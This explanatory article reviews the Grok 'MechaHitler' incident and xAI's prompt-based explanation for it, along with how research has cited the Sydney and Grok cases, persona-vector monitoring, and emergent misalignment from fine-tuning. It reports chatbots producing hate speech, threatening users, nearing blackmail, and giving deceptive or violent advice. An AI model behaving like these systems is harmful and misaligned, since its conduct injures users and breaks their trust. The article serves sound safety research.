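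In another exchange, a user appears to have made Grok choose between "MechaHitler" and an antisemitic nickname. Grok chose the first and described itself as "efficient, unyielding and engineered for maximum based output". "Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks without caring who objects. Anna Salamon, whom Zvi quotes, thought it unfair to call this "proclaiming itself MechaHitler". Zvi thought it only a bit of a stretch, because the question didn't require Grok to embellish the name. In a screenshot that spread widely the same day, Grok opens a reply with "Yo, MechaHitler here". When users challenged it afterwards, Grok called the name "pure satire".

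On 9 July Musk gave his own explanation on X, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". PC Gamer places the remark in the Grok 4 livestream that evening, but Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that Musk made it earlier in the day and that the livestream's presenters never mentioned the incident. Musk later blamed a "system prompt regression", a change that brings back an old fault.

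Compliance is a good explanation for the name, which users had supplied, and for Grok's reply under Torba's post, where the question invited a hateful answer. It is a weaker explanation for the comment on the surname, since the user had only asked who the woman was. Engadget also reported that Grok had used "88", a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", without any prompting. Such claims are hard to verify because there may have been invisible instructions. But Musk's explanation requires that a user steered Grok each time, and no steering is visible in the Steinberg thread.

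### xAI's tests, ablations and the three lines

xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" in a thread on X that most reports date to 12 July, though Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) puts it late on the night of the 11th. In the thread, xAI set out how it normally tests Grok, what had gone wrong and how it had found the cause.

xAI normally tests a new language model in two stages. It first evaluates the model alone, for "raw intelligence and general hygiene". It then connects the model to the @grok software and tests the two together, with the bot's own system prompt and tools. In the second stage, testers try to provoke bad replies and check how the bot handles the range of personas found among X's users. xAI did not say whether the 7 July update went through either stage. The update changed the code around the model, so a procedure designed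 for new models could have missed it.

According to xAI, the update accidentally appended old instructions to the model's input. The thread lists eleven instructions. Some were harmless, such as those to answer in the language of the post and leave out links. Others described a "maximally based" AI character that was extremely sceptical and did not defer to mainstream authority.

Staff then carried out what xAI called "multiple ablations and experiments" to find which instructions had caused the replies. xAI concluded that three of the eleven were responsible:

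- one that told Grok to be plain-spoken and not to worry about offending the politically correct;
- one that told it to work out a post's tone, context and language and to mirror them in its answer;
- one that told it to reply "just like a human", keep the post engaging and not repeat information already in it.

xAI assigned several effects to these lines. They led Grok to set aside its "core values" in some circumstances for the sake of an engaging reply, which could then contain unethical opinions. They also made it reinforce whatever leaning users had already introduced, including hate speech in the same thread. xAI tied only one effect to a single line. The instruction about tone, it said, led Grok to give more weight to matching earlier posts than to answering responsibly or refusing.

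By this explanation, the thread under Torba's post would have worked roughly as follows. The software gives the model a string of antisemitic comments ending in a question. The instruction to reflect their tone makes agreement more likely, and the instruction about offending people removes a reason to hold back. A bland refusal would not be engaging or sound much like the other posts in the thread. Grok's answer then adds another hostile post to the thread, which the software may give to the model when the next user tags it. xAI did not describe this last step, which is an inference from how the Grok account works.

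xAI said it had deleted the appended instructions, rerun simulations of the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's behaviour, rebuilt the system to prevent further abuse, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. It maintained that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". By this account, the fault lay in the code that assembled the model's input, and the weights had not changed on the night of 7 July.

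The company's first position was slightly different. In the statement of 8 July, which Zvi reproduces, the Grok account thanked X's users for helping xAI to "update the model where training could be improved". Grok's remark about "an earlier model iteration" also pointed to the model, although a chatbot's statements about which version of it is running are unreliable.

xAI published its conclusions from the ablations but no results. The thread gives no rate of hateful replies with the three lines present and none with them removed. It doesn't include the test posts, how many times staff ran each one or how they decided that a reply was unacceptable. These details matter because a single clean reply after an edit could be luck. It is also unclear whether staff removed the lines one by one or together. Three instructions can be present or absent in eight combinations, and only a comparison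 across them would show whether one line was enough or whether the lines had to act together.

xAI also did not name the model that was running. Czopek describes it as Grok 3, which Grok 4 replaced on 9 July. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read relays a suggestion by Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, that xAI had already put Grok 4 on the account without announcing it. Walls pointed out that Grok had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person as Musk during the episode, and that Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's opinions. This evidence is only suggestive. Without a version number, nobody outside the company can rerun the test, and whether xAI's ablations settle the cause is still in dispute.

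### The published prompts and the plan to retrain Grok

While Grok was still offline, many people blamed a new line about "politically incorrect" claims in the prompt on GitHub, which xAI removed on 8 July. xAI later named three appended instructions as the cause, and this line was not among them. One of the three sounds similar, but it concerns giving offence and, unlike the published line, doesn't ask for claims to be well substantiated. Zvi did not believe that the published line alone could have caused the outburst, and he was very confident that it would not have done so in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He wrote this three days before xAI identified the appended instructions, so he was not objecting to the company's full account.

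The software developer Simon Willison (2025) searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the blamed line about offending people and did not find it. He noted that xAI updated the GitHub collection by hand, so the public copy could differ from what the bot was using. xAI's claim that the appended text was old has some support. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a news report on the prompt released in May, quotes the line "You are extremely skeptical", which reappears in July's appended list.

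| Date in 2025 | Instructions to Grok | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May | Be "extremely skeptical" and don't blindly defer to mainstream authority or media | Published prompt |
| 6 July | Assume media viewpoints are biased; don't avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims | Published prompt |
| 7–8 July | Eleven further instructions, including the three xAI blamed | xAI's thread of 12 July |
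| 8 July | Line on "politically incorrect" claims removed | NPR |
| 11 July | Act more independently and don't blindly trust secondary sources such as mainstream media | The Decoder |
| 15 July | An earlier prompt restored, again allowing "politically incorrect" answers | The Decoder |

The last two entries come from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. They don't fully match The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, which describes the prompt published after the apology as already permitting politically incorrect claims, but now requiring "empirical evidence". The two articles may describe different files, because xAI kept separate prompts for different versions of Grok.

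To test how much these edits mattered, The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's API, using the prompts from different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although it still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. A version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. The experiment shows that prompts alone could shift Grok's politics. However, it did not test whether Grok would praise Hitler, and the API model may not have been the one that answered on 8 July.

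Musk had also announced that he would change the model itself. In June, after Grok said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly since 2016, he accused it of "parroting legacy media". He planned to use the next model, Grok 3.5 or perhaps Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*). On 21 June he asked X users for "divisive facts", which he defined as politically incorrect but true, to use in training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Covid-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

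xAI's July thread contains nothing about this plan. If the model behind @grok had already been through some of the retraining, the three instructions may have acted on weights that were unusually ready to follow them. Zvi treated fine-tuning as the default explanation for this reason, with the prompt changes helping it along. But he had only Musk's public statements and the replies themselves to go on, and no one has shown that any of the requested "facts" reached the model by 8 July.

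### Grok 4 finds the name again

Grok 4 also used the name "MechaHitler" within a week of its launch, giving it as its surname when users asked. xAI explained on 15 July that the new model had no surname, so it searched the internet for one and found the viral posts about "MechaHitler". xAI said that when users asked for Grok 4's opinion, it similarly looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. Willison quotes both explanations.

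Grok 4 thus treated what other people had written about Grok as evidence of its own identity, including a name that a user had jokingly offered to an earlier model. This time the fault did not require a hostile thread or an instruction to match anyone's tone.

xAI again changed the prompt. It told Grok that outside sources could not be trusted on questions about its identity, behaviour or preferences, and that it should avoid searching in such cases. Soon afterwards the company added the words "even when asked". Another new line required answers to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". For the habit of looking up Musk's opinions, though, xAI conceded that the prompt was not the whole remedy. The Decoder (2025) quotes it as saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

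Grok's deference to Musk caused another episode in November 2025. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* describes users inventing increasingly strange contests and Grok finding a new reason each time for Musk to win. In examples from 20 November collected by the Daily Dot, it favoured him over Bruce Lee in a fight and suggested worshipping him instead of Jesus. Landymore, in *Grok Says It Would Kill Every Jewish Person on the Planet*, reports that Grok chose to save Musk's brain over the world's Jewish population. Users wrote these questions to provoke outrageous answers and shared the ones that worked, so the examples are weak evidence of how often Grok replied this way.

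## How researchers have cited the two incidents

Researchers can use an incident like Bing Chat's or Grok's in three ways. They can mention it at the start of a paper to show that the subject matters. They can base an experiment on it, for example by running the chatbot's leaked instructions on other models. Or they can develop a theory first and then test whether it explains what the chatbot did. An experiment based on the incident provides some evidence about its cause only if it reproduces the failure, and an opening mention provides none.

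A search of a preprint archive, a search of the web and a reading of Anthropic's main publications on personas turned up four works from 2025 and 2026 that name at least one of the incidents. Three use it as an illustration, and one uses it as a source for its design. None tests a finished theory on it. The search was small and probably missed some papers, so these counts are minimums, but it covered Anthropic's work on persona vectors, the Assistant Axis and persona selection, where a reader would most expect to find such a test.

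### Anthropic's opening and the "alter-ego"

Anthropic's post of 1 August 2025 announcing its work on persona vectors opens with both incidents. It describes how Bing's chatbot "famously adopted an alter-ego" called Sydney, which declared love for users and threatened blackmail, and how Grok for a brief period sometimes identified as "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments.

The paper uses the two incidents only as an opening illustration and does not mention them again. Its experiments concern traits such as evil and sycophancy in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Anthropic names emergent misalignment as the inspiration for its training experiments. This is the finding that training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it harmful in general. The real conversations the paper analyses come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset.

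Anthropic's description of Sydney as an "alter-ego" doesn't fit the record well. Microsoft had chosen the name years before the launch, and users in the Indian trial already knew the chatbot by it. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026), of Charles University in Prague, reproduce part of the leaked system prompt. The excerpt begins by describing a "conversational Bing search whose codename is Sydney". If the leak is accurate, the model received the name Sydney before every conversation and was supposed to call itself Bing in public. Milička and Bednářová write that the prompt forbade Sydney to tell users "her real name", which is almost the reverse of Anthropic's description.

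Still, Anthropic's word has some merit. The leaked prompt also calls Sydney an alias, and Ben Thompson of Stratechery distinguished the Sydney character from the ordinary Bing manner that returned when the chatbot ran a search. Users could easily have seen two characters. "Adopted" is more misleading, because it suggests that the chatbot started out as someone else and then turned into Sydney. It would be safer to write that a chatbot with the code name Sydney became hostile or infatuated in some conversations. That wording leaves open whether the chatbot had left the character Microsoft gave it or whether that character behaved this way under pressure.

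A model can drift away from the Assistant persona only if it had that persona to begin with. How much post-training the February model had received is still disputed. In the leaked prompt, Sydney identifies as Bing Search and "not" as an assistant, but this is weak evidence that the model lacked an Assistant persona, because Microsoft may only have wanted the chatbot to use the product's name. Using the term "alter-ego" still assumes a stable original self, which nobody outside Microsoft has been able to examine.

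Other parts of the description are closer to the record. The best-documented declaration of love was to one user, Kevin Roose, rather than to "users". The chatbot's claim to have evidence linking an Associated Press reporter to a murder comes close to blackmail. The sentence about Grok is accurate but incomplete, and "sometimes" and "for a brief period" are sensible qualifications. It omits that users appear to have introduced the name "MechaHitler", and that about three weeks before Anthropic's post, xAI had published an explanation blaming instructions accidentally added to the model's input.

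The omission matters a sentence later, when Anthropic writes that "these issues arise because" the source of models' character traits "is poorly understood". This is a causal claim about both incidents, and none of the experiments tests it. It is defensible to a degree, since the instructions that xAI blamed look fairly mild, and a developer who understood exactly how instructions alter a model's character might have predicted the result. But that would explain why nobody prevented the failure rather than what caused it. xAI says a software update triggered it, and a company that understood character traits perfectly could make the same mistake.

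InfoQ's *Anthropic Investigates How Large Language Models Develop a Character* (2025), an article for software developers, repeats the example of Bing adopting its "Sydney" alter-ego to explain what Anthropic means by a model's personality. In his lecture on character training, Lambert mentions Sydney only in passing, saying that model personality "has made headlines since Sydney" and that developers now engineer it deliberately. The record supports his claim about publicity. For an example of what can go wrong, he uses the flattering GPT-4o update instead.

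### The Assistant Axis and persona selection

The Assistant Axis paper of January 2026 does not name Bing Chat or Grok in its main text, references or appendices. Lu and colleagues write only that models can go "off-the-rails", and ask whether this happens because they move away from the Assistant persona. They use the phrase again for conversations that go wrong because of their content, rather than those in which a user tries a single jailbreak or escalates slowly. They don't say which products or conversations prompted the question.

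The researchers do draw on other real events. On the danger of chatbots encouraging delusions, they cite a June 2025 New York Times report about people whose conversations with chatbots had sent them "spiraling". They then describe a simulated conversation in which a user comes to believe that he or she is awakening an AI's consciousness. The simulation comes close to basing an experiment on a real incident, although it reproduces a type of conversation rather than a particular one.

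Anthropic's accompanying post describes unsettling behaviour more vividly but no more specifically. Its examples are models "adopting evil alter egos", amplifying users' delusions and engaging in blackmail in hypothetical scenarios. Someone who had read the August post might think of Sydney on seeing "alter egos" again. The blackmail, at least, must refer to something else, because Bing Chat threatened real people.

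*The Persona Selection Model*, published the next month, cites both pieces of research as evidence for its theory that post-training selects and refines one character from the many that a model can play. Neither the running text of the full post nor Anthropic's short version names either incident. Both would clearly have fit the post's warning that an AI assistant may pick up habits from bad role models in its training text. Marks and colleagues illustrate that warning with the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, rather than with a real chatbot with a bad reputation, such as Sydney.

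Marks and colleagues apply their theory to other odd behaviour by real models. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Marks and colleagues argue that a model playing the assistant draws on characters from its pre-training text, many of whom are human, and so sometimes plays the assistant as a human.

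Researchers can therefore check a theory against an incident, but this works best when they know how the developer trained the model. For example, Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that Claude's expressions of emotion probably come from human characters in the pre-training text, partly because they know of nothing in its post-training that would directly reward such expressions. Nobody outside Microsoft could make that argument about Sydney, since outsiders don't even agree on whether the February model had been through RLHF. Even with this advantage, Marks and colleagues admit that it is often hard to decide whether a behaviour counts as evidence for their theory. Explaining a behaviour after the fact is also a weaker test of a theory than predicting it.

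None of these publications analyzes Bing Chat. A reader might read about the Sydney incident in the August post, learn there that researchers can find and shift an "evil" direction in a small model, and then see that result cited in the persona selection theory. Each step is reasonable, but together they make it easy to believe that someone has explained Sydney.

### A corpus based on Sydney's prompt

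Among the researchers found, only Milička and Bednářová used either incident to design a study. They wanted a well-documented collection of texts in which AI characters write about relations between humans and AI, and they chose Sydney because of its unusual attitude to people. They generated the texts under three conditions: with no system prompt, with the leaked Bing prompt (which they call Classic Sydney), and with the system prompt "You are Sydney" (Memetic Sydney).

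The last condition depends on the incident's fame. Sydney's conversations, and much writing about them, spread online and entered the training data of later models. A newer model can therefore imitate Sydney without Microsoft's instructions. As Milička and Bednářová acknowledge, it imitates partly the chatbot and partly its reputation.

The task was to write a long fairy tale for a child about two animals, with a hidden meaning. Combining six topics, 21 pairs of animals, three conditions and twelve models gave 4,536 texts. One topic, "your situation", was meant to let the character write about itself without triggering the model's safeguards.

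Under the leaked prompt, Claude 3 Opus refused to write the story 59 times, nearly half of its attempts, and GPT-4o refused 25 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that it was Claude and not Sydney, then wrote the story anyway. All the models wrote shorter stories under the leaked prompt. None of this resembles Sydney's behavior in February 2023, but Sydney had gone wrong in arguments, in long conversations and when users asked about a shadow self, and the study didn't include those conditions.

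Milička and Bednářová attribute the original Sydney to a strange, long system prompt, probably combined with imperfect instruction-tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses) and a badly chosen sampling method (the rule for drawing each token from the model's probabilities). They think the sampling method probably caused Sydney's habit of repeating nearly identical phrases. Gwern Branwen had taken this habit as a sign that the model had not been through RLHF, but it is weaker evidence for that if a sampling setting could also produce it.

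The corpus doesn't provide enough evidence to choose between them. Milička and Bednářová found the repetitive style in a story by Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing Memetic Sydney, though newer models no longer have the sampling problem. This suggests that the model had learned the style from text by or about Sydney. But they give only one passage and don't count how often the pattern appears with and without the name Sydney. They leave later studies to determine whether either Sydney acts more independently than the default character.

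Two further problems limit any experiment with this prompt. First, the published copies lack the sample exchanges that Parakhin described. Second, Milička and Bednářová write that the prompt cannot recreate Sydney even on the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the corpus, because OpenAI no longer offers the versions that Bing used and probably never sold access to them.

| Work | Incident named | How it uses the incident |
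|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, post on persona vectors | Both | Opening illustration |
| InfoQ | Sydney | Illustration, repeated from Anthropic |
| Lambert | Sydney | Passing illustration |
| Milička and Bednářová | Sydney | Source for the experimental design |
| Lu and colleagues | Neither | None |
| Anthropic, post on the Assistant Axis | Neither | None |
| Marks and colleagues | Neither | None |

### The case for citing the incidents, and the case against

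The Bing Chat and Grok incidents are good evidence that persona failures matter, because large companies released both products and members of the public received the threats and hate speech. Laboratory work on personas needs some link to real products like these. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that none of their three models is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. They also concede that the conversations in their main drift experiments, in which another language model played the user, are probably not fully realistic. Their results alone could be read as showing only that small models misbehave when other models push them.

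Naming an incident also lets readers check it. The New York Times printed Roose's whole conversation, and many of Grok's posts survive in screenshots. The phrase "off-the-rails" alone doesn't tell readers which incident to look up, although Lu and colleagues partly compensate by publishing the full transcripts of their own case studies.

The main objection to citing the incidents is that readers may mistake an illustration for an explanation, and wording like Anthropic's "these issues arise because" encourages that mistake. Microsoft blamed long sessions and xAI blamed added instructions, but citing the incidents together implies that they are the same kind of event. They may be similar, since both companies mentioned the chatbot matching the tone of earlier messages, but Anthropic doesn't make that argument. The incidents are famous because they were extreme, so they reveal little about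 how often a chatbot's character shifts in ordinary use.

Each retelling of the Sydney story could also do harm by making the character slightly easier for future models to play. This inference rests on a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, in which adding more descriptions of malign AI behaviour to a model's pre-training text made the resulting assistant behave worse. Research papers presumably account for very few of the retellings compared with press coverage, so this is hardly a reason to stop citing the incidents.

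Confusing illustration with explanation is easier to avoid. Anthropic could have avoided it with one more sentence giving the causes that Microsoft and xAI had reported and noting that the experiments used other models.

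## Trait directions: finding, monitoring and shifting a character trait

Anthropic's automated procedure for finding a persona vector starts with the name and a short description of a character trait. The company worked mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

### From a description to a direction

The procedure needs replies from the same model with and without the trait. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes using five pairs of system prompts and 20 questions that give the trait a chance to show. In each pair, one prompt brings out the trait and the other suppresses it. For sycophancy, one prompt might tell the model to agree with whatever the user believes, and the other might tell it to correct mistakes. A question might ask what the model thinks of a hopeless business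 plan. The model answers every question under every prompt, which gives 5 × 2 × 20 = 200 replies.

Some replies don't follow their prompt, so in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had a second model score each reply from 0 to 100, once for the intended character and once for coherence. They kept only the replies that passed on both. The software averages the activations at one layer over the tokens of each reply, then takes the difference between the two groups' averages, as in the earlier rudeness example.

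How well a trait direction works depends on the layer. Anthropic's researchers tested every fourth layer and found that the most effective one for evil and sycophancy was layer 20 of 28 in Qwen and layer 16 of 32 in Llama.

Suppose the layer computes only two numbers. Two flattering replies have average activations of (9, 6) and (11, 10), and two plain ones have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The group averages are (10, 8) and (2, 2), so the trait vector is (8, 6). Its length is $\sqrt{8^2 + 6^2} = 10$, and dividing by this gives a direction of (0.8, 0.6). If a new reply has the activation (7, 4), its projection is

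$$7 \times 0.8 + 4 \times 0.6 = 8.0$$

The average for flattering replies projects to 12.8 and the average for plain replies to 2.8, so the new reply lies a little over halfway from the plain average to the flattering one.

Suppose a third reply in this example had ignored the flattery prompt and come out at (1, 2). Without the filter, it would have lowered the flattering average to (7, 6) and shortened the vector to (5, 4). With enough such replies, the two averages would be nearly equal, and the difference between them would be mostly noise.

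### Three checks on the direction

Subtracting one average from another always produces a vector, even if it is unrelated to the trait, so Anthropic first checked its vectors by steering with them. When the researchers added the evil vector, the model began to talk about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent information. These effects can be modest. In one set of tests on OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, Moskvoretskii and colleagues raised the average evil score by about 10 to 13 points out of 100, from 1.6.

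For the second check, Anthropic wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and asked the model questions under each. The researchers measured the projection before the model began its reply. Replies showed more of the trait when the projection was higher, so a monitor that tracks the projection could raise an alarm before the user reads anything harmful.

The researchers built the evil direction from system prompts that encouraged or discouraged evil, then tested it on system prompts that did so to varying degrees. A direction that only detected the system prompt's instructions would therefore also do well on this test. A harder test would hold the system prompt fixed and check whether the projection separates conversations that go wrong from those that don't. The operator of a public chatbot would need a monitor that passes the harder test.

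The third check is whether a trait direction can detect changes caused by training. If training makes a model more sycophantic, its activations on a fixed set of questions should lie further along the sycophancy direction afterwards. Anthropic tested this with datasets built to produce such shifts, and reports that projections onto the trait directions do detect them. One dataset consisted of wrong answers to maths problems. Models trained on it became more sycophantic, more inclined to make things up and, perhaps more surprisingly, more evil.

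### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published the discovery that inspired those datasets, emergent misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Betley found it by chance while fine-tuning a model on insecure code for another experiment. He asked the model about its own alignment and got the reply that it was misaligned.

In the study that followed, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. It expressed hostility to humans, recommended violence and gave deceptive advice. Beckmann and Butlin report that 50% of its answers were misaligned, against 0% for a control model trained on secure code. The 50% figure is second-hand, and such rates depend heavily on the questions and on how strictly the grader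 judges, so it isn't directly comparable with later results.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) then tested how general the effect was. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each kind of answer and gave them 44 test prompts. They counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical, so a stated wish for more power was not enough.

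Training on wrong answers in any of the eight areas made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than blatantly wrong ones, and they are harder to spot by reading the training data.

Wang and colleagues also got the effect from reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers instead of showing it examples of bad ones. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for giving incorrect replies. In its reasoning, the model sometimes replaced its ChatGPT role with another, such as a "bad boy persona". A score carries far less information than 6,000 written answers. The researchers suggest that it could still have this effect because the model already contained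 some representation of a bad character.

A later replication used open models, which other people can inspect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four of them on subtly harmful answers to medical, legal and security questions, and fine-tuned comparison copies on harmless answers in the same areas. They asked each copy eight open-ended questions 30 times and had GPT-4o-mini grade the replies. The last column of the table gives the highest rate they produced in a comparison copy by steering with one internal feature.

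| Model | Misaligned replies after harmful training | After harmless training | Highest rate from steering one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9–27.1% | 0–0.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.7–26.7% | 0–0.4% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7–27.5% | 0–0.4% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.4–35.0% | 0% | 62.1% |

The basic effect therefore holds up well, though Vetter and colleagues acknowledge criticism that this kind of test is unrealistic and that its results depend on the grader's thresholds.

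Text written by people has a much weaker effect. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, domination and abuse. They turned some of these into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the original content and tone. Fine-tuning on the pairs never produced more than 4.6% misaligned replies, and in that case 32% of replies were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini used the same documents only as inspiration for new pairs, the misaligned share reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of replies incoherent. Wang and colleagues had also found that ordinary human-written data produced broad misalignment only when the model became slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. Nobody knows yet whether the machine-written phrasing or the tidy format causes the stronger effect, which matters for judging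 whether retraining on posts by X's users could explain Grok's behavior.

### The "toxic persona" feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. These directions are called features. The persona vector method starts with a named trait and looks for its direction, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds the directions first, and a person or another model then labels each one by reading the text that activates it most strongly.

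The researchers compared each feature's average activation before and after the harmful fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose activation rose most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, adjusting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of replies were incoherent, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The most powerful of the ten features was the one OpenAI's researchers named "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives examples that include German airmen in 1941 laughing about the people they had attacked and a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction. In chats, the feature responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to take on a persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model reply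 like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned copies improved their behavior. This almost completely corrected the copy trained on insecure code, but it helped the one trained on bad legal information less.

Wang and colleagues propose the following explanation. During pre-training, the model learns many characters, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice about cars, so strengthening that character is an efficient way to fit the bad advice. Strengthening it also brings out the character's other habits.

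Beckmann and Butlin add a mathematical reason why training can act this way. A common fine-tuning method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. This add-on can learn to add a constant vector $b$ to every activation. If $b = \alpha v$, where $v$ is an existing trait direction and $\alpha$ is a number, fine-tuning does the same thing as steering. They argue that 6,000 pieces of bad code can't plausibly teach a model whom a villain would invite to dinner, so the weights must already have contained that knowledge.

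However, fine-tuning strengthens more than just "evil". Many of the other nine features concern sarcasm, satire or understatement. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas steering it with a satire feature made it state falsehoods. Copies trained on obviously wrong advice had more active sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers.

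Vetter and colleagues found similar features in the open models. Harmful training strengthened features for jailbreak characters, mockery and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant. Of 126 features that looked promising from their descriptions, only 25 produced misalignment when the researchers steered with them, but features picked at random from the same pool almost never did. How much a feature had strengthened during training did not predict how well it would steer the model.

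This is a weakness in OpenAI's original search, because Wang and colleagues examined only the features that had risen most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that such a search may miss the features that matter in a follow-up, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025). Their alternative needs only one model. They collected 35 prompts to which a misaligned model had given both a good and a bad answer, and estimated how much each feature had raised the probability of the bad answer relative to the good one. This method found more features that could cause or suppress misalignment than the earlier one had.

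The strongest of these was a feature they called "provocative", which responds to heated political commentary and is associated with words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". It also ranked first in a separate experiment on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. A single direction in one model can therefore push it towards both aggression and excessive agreement, which most people would think of as opposites.

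The toxic persona feature may also be useful as a warning. Wang and colleagues could use the change in its activation to separate the misaligned models they examined from the rest without error. When they mixed good and bad training data, the feature's activation rose with as little as 5% bad data, but misaligned replies appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. They conclude that monitoring features can reveal a problem before ordinary tests do.

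Vetter and colleagues' results suggest that monitoring a feature could also give false alarms. When they fine-tuned models on the web documents that had most activated each feature, the feature rose in 21 of 23 cases. But fine-tuning on the human-written documents that they tested for misalignment did not reliably make models misaligned. A rise in a feature is therefore a reason to test the model further, not proof that its character has changed.

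### What "evil" contains and when it forms

Wang and colleagues' explanation requires the bad characters to exist before any harmful fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3, whose developers have released copies saved throughout pre-training. A model at that stage doesn't follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex who means to cause harm and asked what Alex would do, for example if he found a neighbour's lost wallet. They extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour from 17 of the saved copies.

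The researchers could build working directions after only 0.22% of pre-training. The directions may form even earlier, but the method needs a model that can already write coherent text. The evil direction reached its full steering effect early, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end. Directions from early copies of the model also steered the finished chat model, even after several stages of post-training. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, suppressed evil and sycophancy more than any other stage, but the directions survived and steering could still bring the traits out. This fits the theory of Marks and colleagues that post-training selects a character from those the model has already learned.

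The early directions were only rough versions of the later ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The earliest directions scored about 0.3 against those from the end of pre-training. The results were partly weaker for a second model, Apertus-8B. Its earliest available copy, from 1.4% of the way through pre-training, already had usable directions, but directions for the evil trait had almost no effect on the finished chat version if they were extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens.

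The researchers also sorted the evil they had captured into the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four kinds: harm as a means to an end, harm in the name of an ideal, harm for pleasure, and attacks on others by someone whose pride is threatened. Idealism and threatened pride were rare at every stage of training in the replies they used to build the direction, while cruelty for pleasure became more common early on. The extraction prompts partly explain this, because a question about a lost wallet is more likely to lead to a reply about theft than one about wounded pride. Bing Chat, by contrast, became hostile after users contradicted or questioned it. A direction built from prompts like these may capture little of that sort of hostility, even though the label "evil" seems to cover it.

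### Steering against a trait after training

When training has given a model an unwanted trait, the simplest response is to subtract the trait's direction whenever the model runs. Anthropic found that this reversed the changes but made the model less intelligent. Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment in one Gemma 2 model to about 1% by subtracting a feature for megalomaniac declarations. However, the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it, and models trained on bad security advice were the hardest to repair.

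Strengthening features that training had weakened worked about as well. When Vetter and colleagues boosted a feature in Llama for statements about the assistant's role, misaligned replies after harmful medical training fell from 22.9% to 1.7%. Losing the assistant character may therefore matter as much as acquiring a harmful one. The Assistant Axis was designed to measure that loss.

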